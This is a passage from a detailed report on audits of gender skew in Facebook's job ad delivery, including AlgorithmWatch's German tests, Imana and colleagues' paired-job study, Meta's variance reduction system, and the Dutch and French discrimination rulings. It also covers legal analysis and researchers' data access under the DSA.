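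That explanation is doubtful as a general rule. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries, with a bid cap that started at $0.20 per click. They targeted men and women alike, but about 56% of the impressions went to men. Similar campaigns on three other advertising platforms also reached men more often. Capping bids may well reduce a skew, but it evidently doesn't remove every kind. The team would have had to repeat the Facebook ads with capped bids to compare the two companies fairly.

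### Competition, qualifications and short runs

Lambrecht and Tucker offer the best-developed alternative to the idea that Facebook's software follows stereotypes. They found that women cost more to reach than men, and argued that this was because retailers and other advertisers compete for them. Women who saw the study's ad were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%), so a system that looked only for clicks should have favoured women. The imbalance in who saw the ad was also unrelated to how unequal men and women were in each country.

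Competition of this kind can't explain the German results, though it could explain why a single job ad was shown to more men than women. It would have pushed both ads towards men, but the child care ad was shown almost entirely to women. Ali and colleagues make the same argument about their own job ads. Ads that run at the same time with the same audience and budget face the same competitors, so a difference in who sees them has to involve their content.

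Bids from other advertisers could still have widened the gap. Differences in spending could have contributed too, but in Ali and colleagues' budget test they changed the share of men by little more than ten points, far less than the 89-point gap here.

A more difficult objection is that the predictions may have been accurate. Perhaps many more men than women in Germany hold a truck licence or want to drive for a living. Kayser-Bril's choice of jobs only partly addresses this, since an occupation that is not exclusively female can still be overwhelmingly female. Comparing the click rates of the men and women who saw the truck ad would reveal little about women in general, because the 386 impressions for women presumably went to those Facebook considered most likely to respond.

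The experiment therefore can't distinguish a skew that reflects differences in qualifications or interest from one that exaggerates them. The distinction also matters legally, because US employment law accepts a skew caused by legitimate differences in qualification, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). Imana, Korolova and Heidemann later designed an audit to tell the two apart in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021).

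The short runs are a smaller worry. Kayser-Bril would have liked longer ones, but the gap was there from the start, and the American job ads were still heavily skewed after a full day. Facebook's enforcement of its own rules weakened the experiment more. In Spain it suspended all the ads after a few hours as a "get rich quick scheme", and in Poland it suspended two, including one for legal counsels, as ads about "social issues, elections or politics". The comparison across five countries and six jobs is therefore patchy, although none of this affects the German pair.

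The experiment also did not cover race. Sapiezynski saw no reason why Facebook would use a different mechanism in Europe. This is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch could not test it.

### How Google and Facebook responded

Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's repeated requests for comment. A few days after receiving the questions, it suspended the team's advertising account for having "circumvented Google's advertising systems and processes". AlgorithmWatch denies this. RTS reported that Google had removed most of the ads, although they were paid for and still valid.

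After Kayser-Bril sent Facebook his questions, the company telephoned him and asked for all the data and the names and contact details of the journalists he was working with. He refused, and Facebook never answered the questions. AlgorithmWatch described the request as a possible attempt at intimidation. A company facing an accusation has an obvious reason to ask for the data, but it doesn't need a list of journalists to check the data. The timing of Google's suspension also looks bad, but it doesn't prove retaliation, since Facebook had suspended ordinary job ads before anyone sent it questions.

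The findings also reached the French parliament, where Élodie Jacquier-Laforge asked in *Lutte contre les stéréotypes sur internet* (2020) what the government would do about sexism and stereotypes online. Her question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022.

### Discrimination that nobody can see

The legal experts who saw indirect discrimination in Facebook's delivery of the ads told AlgorithmWatch that the same might be true of Google's. Fröhlich argues that Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which forbids discriminatory job advertisements, covers how an ad is distributed as well as its wording. If a restaurant advertised for waiting staff in neutral language but hung the notice only in the women's toilet, men would have almost no chance of applying. The rule also binds everyone involved in advertising the job, so in her view it applies to Facebook even though Facebook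 is not the employer.

Fröhlich leaves open whether the discrimination is direct or indirect, because that depends on how the software works. If Facebook shows truck ads to people because they ticked "man" in their profile, the discrimination is direct, and an employer could justify it only if the job really required a man. If Facebook shows them to people who like a magazine for truckers, and most of those people are men, the discrimination is indirect and easier to justify. But Facebook or the advertiser would have to prove the justification, which would mean disclosing how the algorithm works. Until then, she argues, one should assume the stricter standard applies.

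Her toilet example works only if the notice is posted nowhere else. AlgorithmWatch makes the same assumption when it warns that men would have little chance of applying for a nursing job advertised only on Facebook. If an employer also uses Indeed or a newspaper, the sex that is shown the Facebook ad less often has another way to find the job, and the disadvantage becomes smaller and harder to measure.

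Even where the disadvantage is large, it is hard to imagine who would sue. A female truck driver looking for work can't know which ads Facebook did not show her, and AlgorithmWatch points out that the law puts the burden of proof on the person who complains. Tobias Matzner, a professor of media, algorithms and society at Paderborn University, told AlgorithmWatch that in such cases the combination of a person's data and the platform's predictions keeps the job offer from ever appearing, without a powerful company handing down a rejection.

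Fröhlich considers the possible lawsuits in Germany. The woman could not sue Facebook under the equal treatment act, because Facebook is not the employer. According to the Federal Labour Court, a discriminatory job ad has no direct legal consequence and is only a sign that the employer may have discriminated when it filled the post. To use this as evidence, the woman would have to be one of the few women who saw the ad, or hear about the job some other way, then apply, be turned down, and learn that Facebook had shown the ad mainly to men. The employer's works council could sue over a gross violation, but it would also have to find out about the skew.

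Employers can notice an imbalance more easily, because Facebook shows them the gender breakdown of each ad's audience. However, an employer with a single ad has nothing to compare it with, and correcting an imbalance is difficult. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct one by running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected the ads because US law, to prevent discrimination, forbids aiming a job ad at one sex.

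The European Court of Justice held in the *Feryn* case in 2008 that EU law requires effective penalties for discrimination even when there is no identifiable victim. Fröhlich concludes that Germany should let anti-discrimination associations sue in their own name, since they could then rely on tests like AlgorithmWatch's without first finding a truck driver who missed an ad. Germany's anti-discrimination authority had also called for a change in the law, but in October 2020 AlgorithmWatch did not expect one. A government draft to amend the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) dates from 13 April 2026, according to *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026), a comment on the draft by the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte.

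## Facebook's pressure, controlled studies and discrimination rulings, 2021 to 2026

### The end of the Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch kept its Instagram add-on running after the first results came out, and about 1,500 volunteers eventually installed it. The team also used their data to study politicians' posts, and found that politicians were likely to reach more people if they left out text. Facebook denied this, as it had denied the finding about swimwear. In March 2021 it said it had found "a number of issues" with the methodology, again without naming any.

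In early May 2021, Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company objected that the add-on collected data from its products by automated means, which Facebook's terms of service forbid. Facebook also said the project violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part. It said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter.

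AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only accessing their own feeds and sharing them for research. It added that its server deleted other people's data on arrival, as the published source code showed. The first reply is a good argument for changing the terms, but the clause AlgorithmWatch quotes has no exception for users who consent. In the second, AlgorithmWatch conceded that other people's data reached its server, and under the GDPR, collecting data counts as processing even if it is deleted at once. But Facebook's objection was also incomplete, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data.

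No court considered these arguments. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted the data, though its media partners kept anonymised copies. It said an organisation of its size could not risk going to court against a company valued at one trillion dollars.

Facebook said "We did not threaten to sue them" in a statement printed in Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. The company said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the research could continue in line with its terms. The denial may be true, since "more formal engagement" does not have to mean a lawsuit, but a small non-profit had good reason to think it did. It is also hard to see how the project could have complied, because an add-on that reads a feed automatically breaks a ban on automated collection however carefully it treats the data.

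AlgorithmWatch went public about Facebook's pressure in August 2021, just after Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers whose add-on collected data about ads. Facebook cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as the reason for the shutdown. The agency called this claim "inaccurate" and said it supported the project.

### What the Digital Services Act gives researchers

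AlgorithmWatch asked European lawmakers for a right of access to platform data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, created that right. It provides two routes to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram.

The first is for data that the platform does not publish, such as records of how it ranks posts. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator of the country where the platform is established decides. For Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in late 2021, that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to hand over the data, though the platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a study of job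 ads could qualify. The detailed rules for this route only took effect on 29 October 2025.

The second route covers data that anyone can see on the platform and does not require a regulator's approval. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made even this access too burdensome. That December it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms barred them from scraping its public data, a rule close to the one Facebook had invoked against AlgorithmWatch.

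Being a journalist is not enough to qualify for either route. The first requires affiliation with a research organisation, either a university or a non-profit that does scientific research. The second is also open to researchers at other non-profit bodies if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. A data journalist at AlgorithmWatch might therefore get access to public data, but a reporter at a commercial newspaper would find it harder.

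Article 40 probably would not have protected the Instagram add-on. The posts it recorded were public, but their order in a volunteer's feed was not. A vetted researcher could now request ranking data, but would have to trust the company to supply it correctly. AlgorithmWatch argued in 2021 that nobody should trust the company to do this, because almost half of the British ads in Facebook's public Ad Library had disappeared days before the 2019 general election. A browser add-on would be one way to check the company's data.

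### Equal qualifications, different workforces

Anyone can test how a platform delivers job ads by buying one and reading the report on who saw it. Imana and colleagues did this in February 2021, within the platforms' terms. They named Kayser-Bril's experiment and the American work by Ali and colleagues among the studies that had motivated theirs. Neither study had ruled out that Facebook was steering each ad towards people qualified for the job.

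Their solution was to advertise two jobs that need nearly the same qualifications but have different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, one for pizza and the other for groceries. About 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If Facebook only looked for qualified people, ads for the two jobs should reach the same mix of men and women. If it had learned from who does these jobs now, the Domino's ad should reach more men. (The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report and the ads ran in North Carolina, but the test only needs the direction of the difference to carry over.)

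They built two more pairs in the same way:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, a car dealer | Reeds Jewelers |

Each pair ran at the same time with the same target audience, and the team repeated it on three different audiences. The pictures showed a company logo or an office, to avoid the picture effect that AlgorithmWatch had found in France.

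On Facebook, all nine runs showed a statistically significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine showed a significant skew, and only barely, with a z of about 2.15 against a threshold of 1.96. One such result is unremarkable, because even if LinkedIn had no skew, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time.

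The LinkedIn test, however, can rule out only a large skew, not a modest one. LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the gender of an ad's audience, so the team inferred it from location, as Ali and colleagues had done for race. In the runs for which the paper gives a breakdown, this left out 31% to 44% of impressions. In one of the driver runs, women made up 54% of the remaining impressions for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. That gap is also in the same direction as the one between the companies' workforces, but with about 450 usable impressions per ad, it needed to reach 6.5 points to be statistically significant.

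The ads used the "conversion" goal, under which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad. Men and women might respond differently to the two employers, so Facebook could have attributed the skew to the advertiser's choice of goal. To test this, the team reran the Facebook ads with the "reach" goal, under which the platform seeks as many viewers as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job were still significantly skewed. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore seems to increase the skew but not to be its only source.

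Pairing jobs controls for qualifications better than for interest. More women than men might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, for example because of the hours. The study also doesn't show how much of AlgorithmWatch's 89-point gap between ads for truck drivers and child care workers reflected qualifications, since those jobs require different ones. But it does establish that Facebook skewed job ads by gender even where differences in qualifications couldn't justify it.

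### Meta's variance reduction system

US authorities had meanwhile shifted their attention from how advertisers target ads to how Facebook delivers them. Facebook took two and a half years after ProPublica's 2016 story to stop job and housing advertisers from excluding protected groups, according to MIT Technology Review. A few months later, the US housing department accused it of skewing the delivery of housing ads even when advertisers excluded nobody. In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build a "variance reduction system" to reduce such skews.

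Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Meta first works out an "eligible ratio". It takes everyone the ad could be shown to and counts all the ads of any kind that these people saw in the past 30 days. If men account for half of those impressions, the eligible ratio for men is 50%. Once the ad is running, Meta compares this with the share of the ad's own impressions that go to men:

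variance = ½ × (|eligible − delivered share of men| + |eligible − delivered share of women|)

With only two groups, the variance is the gap between the expected and actual share for either group. If men should get 50% and actually get 40%, the variance is 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires the variance to be at most 10% in 91.7% of ads for gender and in 81% of ads for race.

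To correct a gap, the system changes the ad's bids in the auction. In the earlier invented example, the truck ad lost every auction for women, 1 cent to 1.5 cents. Multiplying its bid for women by 1.6 would win those auctions. But the system could also shrink the gap by lowering the bid for men, which would show the ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. The settlement permits this because it sets no minimum for how many people the ad reaches in total.

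Another gap is that it counts impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad above the minimum size equal weight. Imana and colleagues estimated from a sample of political ads that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, 79% of impressions would escape the racial limit. They do not show that Meta exempts these ads. The outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, could not easily detect such an exemption, because the reviewer works from aggregate data that Meta supplies and runs no test ads.

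So the researchers bought 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, insurance and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

The system clearly worked for race. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance fell from above 10% without the system to below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. The team had to estimate the eligible ratio from the average audience of the corrected ads, which makes the system look somewhat better than it is, but the shift is too large for that to explain. The gender results are less informative because there was little to correct. The variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs.

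With Meta's correction system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost advertisers 12% more per person reached. In a separate test, the researchers found that splitting an ad's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so these losses may be avoidable.

Meta also applies the system to job and credit ads, although the settlement doesn't require it. It worked much less well for these ads. The researchers ran an ad for a hair product that normally went to an audience that was 60–65% Black. The audience was 43–44% Black when they labelled it as a housing ad, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job ad or a credit ad. The test used a single ad that wasn't for a job, and it measured race, so it is very limited evidence of how the system handles the gender skew that AlgorithmWatch found. It is still a good reason not to assume that the housing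 results carry over to employment.

### Global Witness's job ads

The European rulings came from separate tests by Global Witness, a campaign organisation based in England. It began looking at the subject in April 2019, more than a year before AlgorithmWatch published its results. Facebook's Ad Library had shown that only 3% of the people who saw an ad for jobs at Facebook were 55 or older, though nearly 20% of Facebook's British users were. In 2021 Global Witness published results from the UK and complained to the British equality and data protection regulators. It cited AlgorithmWatch's experiment as evidence that the problem was not limited to Britain.

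It then repeated the test in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa and again in the UK. The ads used gender-neutral wording and pictures and linked to real vacancies on Indeed, the portal AlgorithmWatch had used. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes this design in an October 2026 Anadolu Agency interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The Dutch and French ads ran for two days at a time between February and April 2023, according to a CNN report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

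These are some of the results, with the later figures as reported by the British site Ekklesia:

| Where | Job | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| France, 2023 | Psychologist | 12% men |
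| Average of six countries, 2023 | Mechanic | 91% men |
| Average of six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 79% women |

Global Witness's gaps are about as large as AlgorithmWatch's, even though AlgorithmWatch used pictures related to each job. If Global Witness's pictures gave no hint of the occupation, Facebook must be able to produce a large skew from the text or the linked page alone, and AlgorithmWatch's conclusion that Facebook relied mostly on images would need qualifying. Neither group controlled for qualifications or interest. This would seriously weaken a scientific argument about causes, but it mattered less in the Dutch case because of how Dutch law divides the burden of proof.

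### The Dutch ruling

In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann petitioned the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. They could bring the case in their own names, much as Fröhlich had wanted for German associations. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, said in announcing the case that the petition was based on Global Witness's tests. None of the accounts of the ruling mention AlgorithmWatch's experiment.

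In its ruling of 18 February 2025, the Institute first had to decide whether equal treatment law applied to Meta, which was not the employer and argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Institute held that showing job ads on Facebook is a service, and that a company must not discriminate when providing a service. This avoids the obstacle that Fröhlich saw in Germany, where a rejected applicant could only sue the employer.

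Law & More's *Discrimination in recruitment* explains that under the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, complainants only have to present facts that make discrimination plausible. The other side then has to show that it did not break the law. The Institute found that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta, the only party that could look inside the system, then had to explain the skew.

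Meta failed to do so. It acknowledged that its algorithm can use gender, along with age, interests and location. But according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, it did not refute the point that using gender this way could promote stereotyping. The algorithm learns from what people click on, so without monitoring it can reinforce the stereotypes it picks up.

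The Institute concluded from this that Meta has a duty of care. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the ruling, Meta must monitor how far its ad algorithm stereotypes people and take measures to neutralise the effect, and it had not shown that it did either. This may be the most important part of the decision, because it requires Meta to act before anyone complains. Bannor, who was on the winning side, said it was the first time an equality body had confirmed such a duty for a big technology company.

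Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw certain ads more often than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

Meta's failure to rebut a presumption was enough to establish a breach of the law, but the ruling did not establish how the algorithm works or how much of the skew comes from gender data, past clicks, or real differences in who wants to be a chef.

### The French decision

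The complaints in France also relied on Global Witness's tests. Global Witness and French women's rights groups, including the Fondation des Femmes, filed the complaints with the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), an independent authority that deals with discrimination. On 10 October 2025 the authority too found indirect discrimination. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes it as saying that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender".

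That phrase is close to the definition of direct discrimination. Meta had also told the Dutch Institute that gender was one of its data points, which by Fröhlich's reasoning also suggests direct discrimination. Both bodies nevertheless chose the milder category, indirect discrimination. Meta could therefore still argue in a later case that its delivery of job ads serves a legitimate aim and is necessary to achieve it.

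According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure job ads are non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta rejected the decision on 4 November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options", a spokesperson said.

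In the Dutch case, Meta had pointed to its ban on advertisers targeting job ads by gender. That is a reasonable answer to what ProPublica found in 2016, but it doesn't address these complaints, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender and the skew arose when Facebook delivered the ads.

Neither decision forces Meta to change its system. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and it cannot impose fines. The Défenseur makes recommendations, and its main remedy if a company ignores them is to say so publicly in a special report. Either decision could influence a court case against Meta, but a judge would be free to disagree.

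The French deadline passed in early 2026. Anadolu Agency interviewed Bannor that October, and its report described both decisions but mentioned no appeal, court case or change to how Facebook delivers job ads in Europe.
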